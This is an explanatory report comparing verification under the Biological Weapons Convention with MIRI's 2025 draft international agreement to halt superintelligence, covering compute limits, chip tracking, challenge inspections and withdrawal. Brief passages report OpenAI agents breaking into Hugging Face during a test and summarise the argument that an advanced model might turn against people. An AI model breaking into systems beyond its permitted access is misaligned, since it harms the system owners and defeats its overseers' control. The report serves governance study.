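The Soviet Union drafted and looked after the treaty together with the United States and Britain. Around the time it signed, in the early 1970s, it began to expand its weapons programme. Much of the new work was done at Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed vaccines and other medicines. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Its scientists bred germs that resisted antibiotics, and at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan they built a plant that could make hundreds of tonnes of anthrax in a war. Many of them believed that the Americans had secretly kept a programme too, and the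 treaty gave them no way to find out.

In April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, apparently because workers had failed to replace a filter. At least 66 people died. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and it repeated this explanation when the United States asked for one under Article V in 1980. The United States never took the case to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1988 Soviet doctors toured American cities to present this explanation, and some Western scientists found it plausible.

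The evidence against it came from local people. Two pathologists had hidden tissue samples showing that the victims had breathed in the spores. In 1992 and 1993, a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson interviewed survivors and families and mapped where each victim had been during the day of 2 April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory. Animals had died in villages further along that line, up to 50 km away, and weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction that day.

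By then the government had changed. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in May 1992, 13 years after the outbreak, that the military had caused it. An inspector with access to the hospital in 1979 could probably have disproved the meat story within days.

### The visits of the 1990s

Western governments learned how large the programme was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. The United States and Britain confronted Soviet leaders privately, and in January 1991 a joint team visited four Biopreparat sites. The visitors saw large fermenters and chambers for testing aerosols, which seemed excessive for medical research, but their hosts insisted that the work was defensive and kept them out of some rooms. Ken Alibek, then Biopreparat's deputy head, later described how staff had moved incriminating equipment beforehand and stalled the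 visitors with long talks and meals. A Soviet team visited four American sites that December.

In September 1992 the three governments agreed on a broader arrangement that let each visit the others' non-military biological sites at any time, take samples and interview staff. Visits to military sites were to follow.

British and American teams visited several Russian civilian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams visited plants in both countries, including some owned by the drug company Pfizer. One Pfizer plant had been built during the Second World War to make biological weapons, and Russian officials suggested that the United States was still holding it in reserve. American drug companies later cited this experience when they argued against routine visits. Russia would not open its military laboratories, and the visits lapsed. The US government says that Russia still has an offensive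 programme, which Russia denies.

### Russia's complaint of 2022

Russia made the only complaint so far under Article VI. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, it accused the United States of running weapons research in Ukrainian laboratories. The laboratories had received American money from a programme that began in the 1990s to secure former Soviet weapons and materials. The United States and Ukraine said the laboratories did public health work. Before making the complaint, Russia called a formal meeting under Article V, which took place in Geneva in September and ended without agreement. Only a few countries supported the Russian claims.

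Russia then asked the Security Council to set up a commission of its 15 members to investigate. On 2 November, Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even without the Western vetoes.

The accusation was probably false, and Russia produced no convincing evidence for it. But the Council had no independent inspection report. UN disarmament officials told the Council that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine and had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate. A trusted inspectorate could have helped Ukraine clear its name. Governments worried about exposing their own laboratories tend to overlook this benefit.

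### The verification protocol

After the Cold War, members tried to add inspections to the treaty. They started with a technical study, VEREX, for which government experts met four times in 1992 and 1993. The experts examined 21 possible measures, including reading scientific journals, analysing satellite pictures, interviewing staff, auditing records and taking samples. In September 1993 they concluded that no measure would be enough alone but some combinations could help. For instance, a list of a laboratory's equipment cannot show what its scientists are growing, but it becomes more useful if an inspector can compare it with purchase records and a few samples.

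Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in January 1995 under the name of the Ad Hoc Group. In March 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, put forward a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have created an organisation with its own inspectors and three main tools:

- **Declarations.** Members would have to report biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and some other work with dangerous germs.
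- **Visits.** Up to four inspectors would visit randomly chosen declared sites for two days, with two weeks' notice. The host would decide how much they saw, and they could not demand samples. If a declaration was unclear, the organisation could also ask for a clarification visit.
- **Investigations.** A member could request an investigation of a suspected attack or a suspicious outbreak, or of any facility, declared or not. An investigation of a facility would need a majority vote in the organisation's council.

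The random visits were much weaker than the OPCW's routine inspections of chemical plants. An accuser would also have had to win a majority before an inspection could go ahead, whereas an OPCW challenge inspection goes ahead unless the council stops it.

On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador to the talks, Donald Mahley, rejected the text and said that redrafting could not fix it. At the review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year. The group has not met since.

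Iran, China and others were also obstacles, because they wanted the protocol to loosen Western controls on exports of biological equipment. Several parts of the text were still in dispute, but most American allies wanted to continue. CBW Events (2025), a newsletter that reports on the Convention's meetings, observes that the group negotiating the protocol could have carried on if its rules had not required consensus. The group's mandate technically survives, and the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) notes that the current talks do not affect it.

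### Whether weak inspections would have been better than none

The American government argued that the protocol would miss cheaters. A country with a secret programme would not declare it, or would hide it in a vaccine plant, where fermenters are normal equipment. With two weeks' notice and control over what visitors saw, the country could remove the evidence before they arrived and then claim that they had found nothing wrong.

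A secret American experiment suggests that a small germ factory can be built without being noticed. In 1999 and 2000, a Defense Department team bought ordinary commercial equipment and used it to build one in the Nevada desert, where they made a harmless relative of anthrax. The project cost about $1.6 million, and the purchases apparently attracted no attention.

The United States also feared that inspections would expose secrets. An inspector who learned how a biodefence laboratory tested its vaccines might learn which germs could evade them. At a drug company, a visitor could pick up on a swab a strain of bacteria that may have taken years to develop, then grow more at home. A sample stolen from a chemical plant can't be multiplied this way.

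But these secrets also gave other countries a reason to want visits. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed the Nevada factory and two other projects. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, and military intelligence planned to make a strain of anthrax that might defeat the American vaccine. The government said all three projects were defensive. Some arms control specialists thought the bomb violated the treaty, and the United States would have been suspicious if Iran had built it.

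Supporters of the protocol replied that inspections could deter a government by creating enough risk of exposure, even if they did not catch every cheater. Suppose a secret programme needs ten years. If visits, declarations and tips together give a 10% chance of exposing it each year, the chance over ten years is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the annual chance is 1%, the total is under 10%, which a determined government might well accept. Much of the dispute was therefore about the annual chance of exposure, which no one could measure. In the 1990s Britain and other countries held practice visits at their own laboratories and factories and reported that inspectors could learn useful things without seeing trade secrets, although nobody in those exercises was trying to hide a weapon.

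The best real test is Iraq, where UN inspectors had far stronger powers after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq said its plant at al-Hakam made animal feed, and visits alone did not disprove it. The breakthrough came when suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. Its hospitals needed only a small fraction of that, and Iraq could not account for about 17 tonnes. Although Iraq was under sanctions and inspectors were free to go anywhere, it took four years to admit, in July 1995, that it had produced biological agents. It admitted putting them into weapons only after a senior official defected in August.

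Iraq's case suggests that biological inspection can work when inspectors have powers and trade data far beyond those in the 2001 text. The text was weak partly because the United States itself had pushed during the negotiations for limits on visits. The United States held that an ineffective protocol would be worse than none because it would create false confidence. But the Convention had already created much false confidence in the 1980s without any inspections. Even a limited inspectorate would have given its members trained staff and a right of entry that they could have strengthened later.

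### The working group since 2022

After 2001, members mostly avoided discussing verification until their review conference in 2022, which set up a working group to strengthen the Convention. The group covers seven topics, including compliance and verification, and decides by consensus. By the end of August 2026, it had used 55 of its 60 negotiating days.

The draft report would not create an inspectorate. It would mainly set up a body to review scientific developments, another to organise aid and cooperation, and a further working group to discuss verification, including possible legally binding measures. By the end of the August session, negotiators had agreed formally or informally on 93.5% of the text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). But agreement on single paragraphs lapses if the members don't adopt the whole report, and the remaining text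 includes some of the oldest disputes. Members still disagree about export controls, as NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also reports.

Iran and Russia have raised most of the recent objections. In December 2025 the annual meeting of members could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure, and closed on the first of its three scheduled days. CBW Events noted that about a dozen delegations spoke in the argument and none explicitly supported Russia's position. Decisions require consensus, so Russia could block agreement without their support.

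The working group's last five days are scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, told the August session that he remained optimistic but that the whole process could implode without an agreement.

### The American proposal to use AI

In September 2025, after 24 years of American reluctance, President Trump surprised the UN General Assembly by announcing a US effort to enforce the Convention through "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025) reports in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel doubts that AI can solve the verification problem but thinks diplomats should use the political opening.

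The White House published no plan. On 15 December, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, spoke about the proposal at an event in Geneva. The event's flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as the first discussion question. DiNanno suggested that AI could help countries fill in their declarations, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He said it might "possibly support eventual verification measures". In The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a blogger who has followed the Convention for decades complains that officials avoided questions about how such a system would work or why anyone would trust it.

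Some of these uses are realistic. Software that compares scientific papers, purchases and shipping records might have detected Iraq's growth medium sooner. But someone would still have to visit the plant, and the Convention gives no one the right to do so. A government could also feed the software false data. DiEuliis, in *Artificial Intelligence*, warns that states or others could manipulate AI tools to hide activity and undermine trust.

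When the working group discussed verification in August 2026, the American delegation questioned the words "legally-binding". So the United States seems more willing to offer software than to accept inspections.

### What AI has in common with biology

AI is at least as hard as biology to divide into peaceful and hostile work. The fermenter that makes a vaccine can make anthrax, and the chips that train a medical model can train one that finds weaknesses in computer networks. If a treaty banned AI "for hostile purposes", inspectors could learn little about the owner's intentions from the equipment, just as in a vaccine plant. A limit on the size of training runs would avoid some of this problem, because inspectors can estimate computing power without judging anyone's motives, and computing power is a better measure of danger than any available in biology.

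Biological weapons and AI differ most in the size of the facilities they require, at least for now. A few people can grow dangerous bacteria in a room, while the largest training runs need tens of thousands of chips and the power to run them. But a finished model runs on far fewer chips, and copying its weights is even easier than growing bacteria from a vial. If training also becomes much cheaper, as Miotti fears, inspectors would have to search for small hidden AI sites and would face many of the difficulties that led the United States to reject the 2001 protocol.

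Companies in both fields also have secrets that a single sample can give away, such as a drug company's strain of bacteria or an AI company's model weights. American drug companies helped weaken the protocol for this reason, and AI companies would have even more to lose from a careless inspection. AI companies may also have more influence, because their governments see AI as a source of military and economic power.

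Biological weapons never spread as widely as many people feared, and CBW Events gives the Convention a good part of the credit. But generals also had doubts about weapons that could infect their own troops, and most governments could give them up without losing much. Few governments think they could give up advanced AI so easily, so a treaty limiting it could rely far less on members not wanting to cheat.

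## A draft AI agreement worked through: the 2025 MIRI proposal

The fullest published draft of an AI agreement comes from four researchers at MIRI and has no official standing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains 15 articles, with a commentary on each. The researchers describe many of their numbers as best guesses, leave much of the detail to annexes, and expect governments to negotiate a different text.

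Scher and colleagues believe no one should build superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which could take decades. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues argue that no one can reliably control a model's goals with today's training methods, so a far more capable model might well turn against people. Many researchers think this is less likely than they do. In a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, only 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues reply that governments would not accept even a 10% risk of extinction from any other technology.

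The 2025 MIRI proposal acknowledges that a halt would give up useful AI, hurt the industry and financial markets, end the American lead and expose some secrets to inspectors. Governments could also abuse their new powers over data centres and researchers.

The political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeated in a conference version published under the same title in July 2026. MIRI answers in its *Summary* (2026) that political will often appears suddenly, for example after a crisis or near miss. The break-ins by AI agents that July were a small test of this. The appeal by 22 leaders followed within two months, but the American government, without which the agreement could not work, still rejected any new agency.

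### A council of two

The agreement would have two governing bodies. The Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and could admit others later. It would set policy and the budget, appoint the director-general and approve challenge inspections. All these decisions would need consensus, so either country could block them. Either could also veto any decision of the Coalition Technical Body, which would do the monitoring and inspection.

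Besides its legal and financial staff, the Coalition Technical Body has five divisions:

- Chip Tracking and Manufacturing Safeguards follows chips from the factory to the data centre.
- Chip Use Verification Safeguards checks what the chips are doing.
- Research Controls decides which research to restrict.
- Information Consolidation collects declarations, intelligence and tips.
- Technical Reviews tests new models to see whether the limits need to change.

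The director-general serves a four-year term and can serve a second. If a delay would endanger security, he or she can immediately change the limits on training, chip clusters or research, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

The draft gives no figure for staff or spending. Only Council members pay into the regular budget, and they must set its size by consensus, so either founder could keep the agency short of money. The consensus rule would also partly protect the director-general, since neither country could force a dismissal alone. At the OPCW, American pressure was enough to get Director-General José Bustani removed in 2002.

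Other governments that joined would have no vote. The Council could invite some of them to its discussions, but amendments would take effect as soon as the Council agreed, even for members that objected. They had far more say in an earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which is on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That draft had an annual conference of all members and a 15-seat council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. Most council decisions required a simple majority.

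Scher and colleagues justify the smaller council by pointing out that no AI agreement can work without the United States and China, and that two governments can change the rules faster than 15 can. Their draft does avoid one inequality of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because its limits on AI bind the two leading powers as well as everyone else.

### What the draft bans and monitors

| Activity | Rule |
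|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training above 10²² FLOP but within these limits | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared, monitored facilities |
| Smaller clusters | Free, unless someone links them or uses them for banned training |

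The draft sets a separate limit for existing models because anyone can already download the weights of many of them. Governments can no longer stop people from using these models, but they might still be able to stop large improvements to them.

The draft's main limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, is low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as much to train its V3 model, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of eight proposals for AI agreements, lists three others that specify a ban. One sets the limit at 10²⁵ FLOP, and the other two, including Miotti's, set it at 10²⁷, a thousand times MIRI's. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, and because better algorithms get more out of the same computing power each year. The agency could allow exceptions,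 even above the limit, for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Under the draft, unauthorised training above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove what the developer intended.

Suppose a Canadian company wants to train a translation model with 10²³ FLOP. Canada must first report the run to the agency and give agency staff supervised access to all training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors then come to the data centre and check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. They may not take away any data or storage devices. Inspectors from both countries must approve the run in writing. During training, the agency can ask for copies of the partly trained model (checkpoints) and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

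Either inspector can refuse approval, and the draft sets no deadline for a decision. In the earlier version, 30 days of silence counted as approval, although the agency could ask for more time. Under the new rule, a government could use its inspectors to hold back a competitor's commercial projects. The United States and China could each retaliate in the same way, but Canada could not because it would have no inspectors of its own.

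### How long a banned training run would take

The limits on clusters and on training fit together through a simple calculation. An H100 can do about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and about twice as many with less precise 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume that a developer uses 8-bit numbers and gets half the theoretical speed in practice. The doubling and the halving cancel out, leaving 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each chip, or about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ for 16 chips. Therefore 16 chips need

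10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, to reach the monitored level

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or two years, to reach the ban

On the same assumptions, 100,000 chips do 9.89 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach the ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 10,100 seconds, or 2.8 hours. These assumed speeds are fast, and with 16-bit numbers and 40% of the theoretical speed, 16 chips would take about five years to reach the threshold.

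| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Could governments find the site? (Scher and colleagues' view) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Easily |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Probably fairly easily |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Possibly difficult |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Probably difficult |

These times are too short for periodic inspections like the IAEA's to work at a large data centre. The IAEA aims to check highly enriched uranium once a month, and in that time 100,000 chips could complete more than 250 training runs at the ban threshold. An agency would need some form of permanent monitoring.

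Hidden sites with around 1,000 chips are a harder problem, because governments might not find them and each could break the ban in 12 days. The necessary chips may already be in circulation, since Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. But such a site would probably not be dangerous for some time. Scher and colleagues do not expect a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP using 2025 algorithms to be dangerous, and 1,000 chips would need about 32 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

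Better algorithms would shorten these times. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After four years at that rate, developers would need 1/81 as much (3⁴ = 81), so 16 chips could do in about nine days what takes them two years now. The invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, produced about two years' worth of this progress in one step.

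A developer could also try to join many small clusters. If 100 groups of 16 chips could work together without losing speed, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 7.3 days. The draft therefore counts chips as one cluster if they work together or if fast connections link them, even when they are in different buildings. It also restricts research into training across scattered sites.

### Following the chips

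Governments would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared facility. They would also have to give the agency a register of the chips, with serial numbers where possible, and update it every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals, though MIRI notes that a well-funded university laboratory might have a cluster about this large. Companies could keep their chips. A large data centre could usually stay where it was, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a shared site and use it remotely.

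The 120-day deadline in Article V is probably too short. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues suggest registering all clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They allow two years for the rest. A government could therefore miss the deadline despite trying to meet it, which would make cheating harder to recognise.

The agency would monitor the plants that make AI processors, the special memory they need and the finished servers, and it would track each new chip until someone installed it in a declared facility. Any factory the agency could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as a working one until the agency certified its destruction.

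Members could normally sell chips to each other but not to countries outside the agreement. Selling chip-making machines, even to another member, would need the consent of the whole Council, because a country could join, build factories and then leave. The Council could also limit worldwide production so that no country built up a large stock.

Much of this depends on Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues propose something similar for Taiwan's chip factories.

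### Checks on data centres and researchers

At declared data centres, the agency could station inspectors, install tamper-proof cameras and measure electricity use, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what their chips were working on, and the agency could repeat some of the work to verify this. If it still could not rule out banned training, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and the agency would keep checking that they stayed off.

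Permanent monitoring could require a large staff. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps two resident inspectors at each American nuclear power plant. An agency that did the same at 500 data centres would need 1,000 inspectors, more than three times as many as the IAEA had for safeguards in the early 2020s. Reliable monitoring devices inside the chips would reduce this number, but Scher and colleagues think the devices could take two to five years to develop.

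The draft allows less physical access and more automatic monitoring at sites that matter for national security. Military and intelligence services would probably insist on that. But a government that wanted to cheat would have good reason to do it at one of these sites.

The checks focus on training, so people could keep using existing models. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought these models could not yet do much to help create superintelligence, but warned that monitoring their use would become harder as they improved. Their judgement looks less reliable after 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a test broke into Hugging Face. Monitors that looked only for large training runs would not have noticed them.

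Limits on computing power also leave researchers free to look for more efficient methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which uses the MIRI draft as its example, gives this as a reason to restrict research. The MIRI draft restricts work on more powerful or more efficient training methods for general-purpose AI, and on better AI chips and ways of making them. It allows medical and other specialised research as long as the work does not make AI more capable in general.

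To check this, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted subjects or were working on something close to them. The agency could also monitor where these people worked and place auditors in organisations that seemed risky. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are essential. Interviewing all 5,000 once a year would mean 20 interviews every working day, which is feasible, while interviewing the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences would mean 280.

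A researcher's own government may send an official to observe the interview and prevent misconduct, but a researcher on a secret state project would be unlikely to reveal it in front of that official. The OPCW had a similar problem in Syria, where Assad's government decided which witnesses the OPCW's experts could see.

The draft's protection for whistleblowers would partly make up for this. Employees, officials and suppliers could report violations to the agency anonymously, despite any confidentiality clauses in their contracts. Governments could not punish them or their families, and other members would have to offer them asylum and safe passage. IAEA safeguards give informants no such protection, although insiders have exposed some of the most important arms control violations, including the Soviet biological weapons programme. Asylum would matter most, because a government running a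 secret project could not be trusted to protect whoever revealed it. Even so, Scher and colleagues admit that a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers might escape notice.

### How a challenge inspection would run

If a government suspected a secret data centre in another member country, the procedure would be as follows:

1. The government takes its evidence to the Executive Council. The agency's own analysis can also prompt the Council to act.
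2. The Council asks for more information, drops the matter or approves an inspection. Approval takes consensus.
3. The host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours of the Council's decision. In the meantime, officials from a member country may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it.
4. The inspectors enter. Both the accuser and the host must have approved them, and the agency keeps lists of approved inspectors for this purpose.
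5. The inspectors tell the Council only what bears on the agreement.

Any one country would have to accept at most 20 of these inspections a year, unless the Council agreed to change the number.

The 24-hour deadline is much stricter than the OPCW's, under which inspectors may have to wait more than four days after landing to enter an undeclared site. The shorter wait would help inspectors find hardware, since a thousand H100s fill 125 ordinary eight-chip servers, which would be hard to get past people searching vehicles at the gate. But the article does not provide for cutting the site's network connection, and the operators could use it to send a model's weights abroad.

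The annual limit could also delay the discovery of a secret data centre. If analysts suspected 100 buildings in one country and only one contained a secret data centre, 20 inspections would give them a one in five chance of finding it in the first year.

The consensus rule is the more serious weakness. If American satellites detected unusual heat from a closed aluminium smelter in China, the United States could ask the Council for an inspection. But China would be the only other Council member, and it could refuse because the draft does not exclude members from voting on their own cases. The United States could do the same if China made the accusation, and either could block an inspection of an ally. Scher and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as their model, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it.

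The earlier version's *Article X* had the same 24-hour period and limit of 20 challenge inspections a year, but required only a majority of the council. Eight of the 15 members could have sent inspectors to the United States or China against its will. The host still had to approve the inspectors, so a determined government might have delayed an inspection by rejecting them. The majority rule would have been much better at exposing violations, but it would also have made the two most important countries less likely to join. Under the later draft, challenge inspections are mainly something the United States and China can jointly impose on other countries.

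### Would separate American and Chinese checks make up for the veto?

Scher and colleagues rely on the two founders to check each other. Each founder would run its own verification effort, using its intelligence services. The agency would have to give both founders everything it received, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. Members could not interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them.

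This would probably work well at declared sites. Neither government would have to trust the other or an international staff, because each would have its own inspectors in the building before any monitored run began. If China turned American inspectors away or disconnected the cameras, the United States would know immediately that something was wrong.

It would work less well at hidden sites, where the veto matters most. Satellites can pick out clusters of more than about 10,000 chips, but for a site with 1,000 the United States might have only a suspicion. A refused inspection would add little to that suspicion, because an innocent government might also refuse to protect a military secret. Suppose American analysts think there is a 10% chance that the smelter hides a data centre. If a guilty government would always refuse and an innocent one would refuse half the time, a refusal raises the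 chance to only about 18% (0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5)). The United States would then have to drop the matter or act on weak evidence.

Other countries would be in a worse position because the draft promises the complete data only to the United States and China. If the two disagreed, everyone else would hear contradictory accounts and have no neutral inspection report to compare them with. The Security Council was in much the same position when Russia complained about Ukrainian laboratories in 2022.

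But formally removing the veto might change little. No member has ever used the Chemical Weapons Convention's stronger procedure, and an American law already allows the president to refuse an inspection. Reciprocity could give governments a better reason to accept some inspections. If the United States blocked a Chinese request, China could block the next American one, and both would lose information they wanted. This reason is weakest for a government that has something to hide.

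### Joining in stages and leaving

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt the whole draft at once. They sketch a hypothetical path with six stages:

1. The United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They begin tracking chips and researching verification methods.
2. They set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems each year, and announce large training runs in advance.
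3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The agreement takes effect and other countries join.
5. Researchers and governments use the time to work on making superintelligence safe, and on problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power.
6. Developers build superintelligence under international supervision.

By late 2026, the two countries had agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, which cover a small part of the first two stages. They had not agreed to exchange lists of chips or announce training runs.

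The agency would also have to prepare before the agreement took effect, because its staff should be at every large data centre on the first day. The appendix calls for governments to train people, install cameras and locate the larger clusters beforehand. Governments prepared for the OPCW's inspections in a similar way, but they already knew how to analyse the chemicals, whereas methods for checking what AI chips are doing are still at an early stage.

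A member could leave the agreement if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. It would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year it would have to hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and chip-making machines, under the supervision of the agency and the Council. After leaving, it could still face the "protective actions" the draft allows against anyone trying to build superintelligence, including military attack as a last resort.

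These terms go much further than those of earlier treaties, and a government determined to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply. It could expel the inspectors and start training at once. With 100,000 chips, it would pass the draft's limit in 2.8 hours and reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months, well before the notice period ended. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its plutonium, and the United States or China would be far harder to coerce.

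Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that would let either country permanently disable the other's chips, or build new chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. They could also keep important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if one of the two withdrew. Any of these would make leaving much harder, but each would require a government to give a rival or a third country power over computers its economy and armed forces might depend on.

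## Whom or what an AI agency would regulate

Any AI treaty would bind states, because only they can sign one, but negotiators would still have to choose what the agency checks. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would spend most of their time on chips, training code and researchers, much as IAEA inspectors measure a company's plutonium.

| What the agency checks | What an inspector would do | What could escape |
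|---|---|---|
| States | Read laws and official reports, and ask the government to explain gaps | Developers whose government is unaware of their work or protects them |
| National regulators | Audit their powers, staff and case files | Whatever the regulator misses, and military projects outside its remit |
| Companies | Examine safety plans, security and test results | Government projects, unknown start-ups and people who download models |
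| Data centres | Count chips, measure power use and look for tampering | Undeclared sites, and often the purpose of the work |
| Chips | Compare serial numbers with a register | Smuggled chips, older chips and those from factories outside the treaty |
| Training runs | Check the computing power, code and data | Small, efficient runs, and later uses of the model |
| Finished models | Test for dangerous abilities | Abilities the tests do not reveal, and secret copies |

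Suppose a French company rents 20,000 chips in an American firm's data centre in Brazil, trains a model there, moves the weights to France and sells access to customers worldwide. Thieves then copy the weights from a French server and run the model on a few dozen chips in a fourth country.

If the agency only read governments' reports, France, Brazil and the United States could each assume that one of the others was watching the company. A chip register would show 20,000 chips in the right building but not what they were being used for. Inspectors in Brazil could have checked the training run but would not have noticed a theft in France. Only an audit of the company's security might have prevented the theft, and the agency would have to test the model to find out how much the theft mattered. Most proposals therefore combine several of these checks and differ mainly in how much of the work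 the agency does itself.

### Certifying national regulators

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues propose leaving companies to their own governments. A new International AI Organization would certify countries:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for AI developers.
2. Each country writes the standards into law and has a regulator enforce them.
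3. The organization audits this national system and decides whether to certify the country.
4. Certified countries ban imports of goods that contain, or whose makers used, AI from uncertified ones. They can also refuse to sell them AI chips.

The organization could make these trade bans a condition of certification. Governments are often tempted to leave treaty enforcement to others, but under this rule, doing so would risk their own access to the market.

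The model for this is civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee their airlines and publishes the results. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can then keep a country's airlines out of the United States if that country's oversight falls short, and China and the European Union have similar policies. In May 2021, for example, the FAA lowered Mexico's rating because of weaknesses at its regulator. Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until the FAA restored the rating in September 2023, even if their safety records were good.

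This design would be easier for countries with leading developers to accept because it would keep foreign inspectors out of AI laboratories. National regulators could also respond quickly to a violation. A country without experts could ask the organization to monitor its companies. Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the structure within six months of a global summit. Britain hosted the first AI safety summit in November 2023, and three years later no such organization exists.

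But the organization's auditors would see the regulator's work, not the AI itself, and even a respected regulator can fail. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the safety assessment to Boeing, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. An AI regulator overseeing its country's most valuable company would probably face at least as much pressure to approve that company's products.

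The American government currently relies on a voluntary accord with its AI companies, so auditors would find little federal regulation to certify. If the organization refused to certify the United States, other countries would have to block products made with American AI, which they would struggle to identify. An airliner has its country of registration painted on it, but a customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car.

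Trager and colleagues exclude AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes. They argue that arms control is slow and that companies lead the field. In 2022, American companies invested about $47 billion in AI and the US government about $3 billion. Experience with regulating civilian AI could also help later with military AI. Starting with civilian AI is sensible, but it leaves a large gap, because a government could take over a project that its regulator had stopped and continue it as secret defence work.

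### Inspecting companies and tracking chips

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would have an international agency monitor companies and chip clusters more directly. Haydn Belfield, who wrote the paper at Cambridge and has since moved to Google DeepMind, describes four institutions that could support each other:

- national rules for training runs above a threshold, which several governments had set at around 10²⁶ FLOP
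- an International AI Agency that develops common standards, checks that companies and governments follow them, and helps spread the benefits of AI
- a Secure Chips Agreement, whose members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that meet the agency's standards
- a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies train the largest models.

The agency would first check whether companies had published the safety policies they promised. It would then try remote monitoring, and only later send inspectors to the largest data centres. To protect trade secrets, inspectors might examine only a random sample of chips for tampering with the monitoring features.

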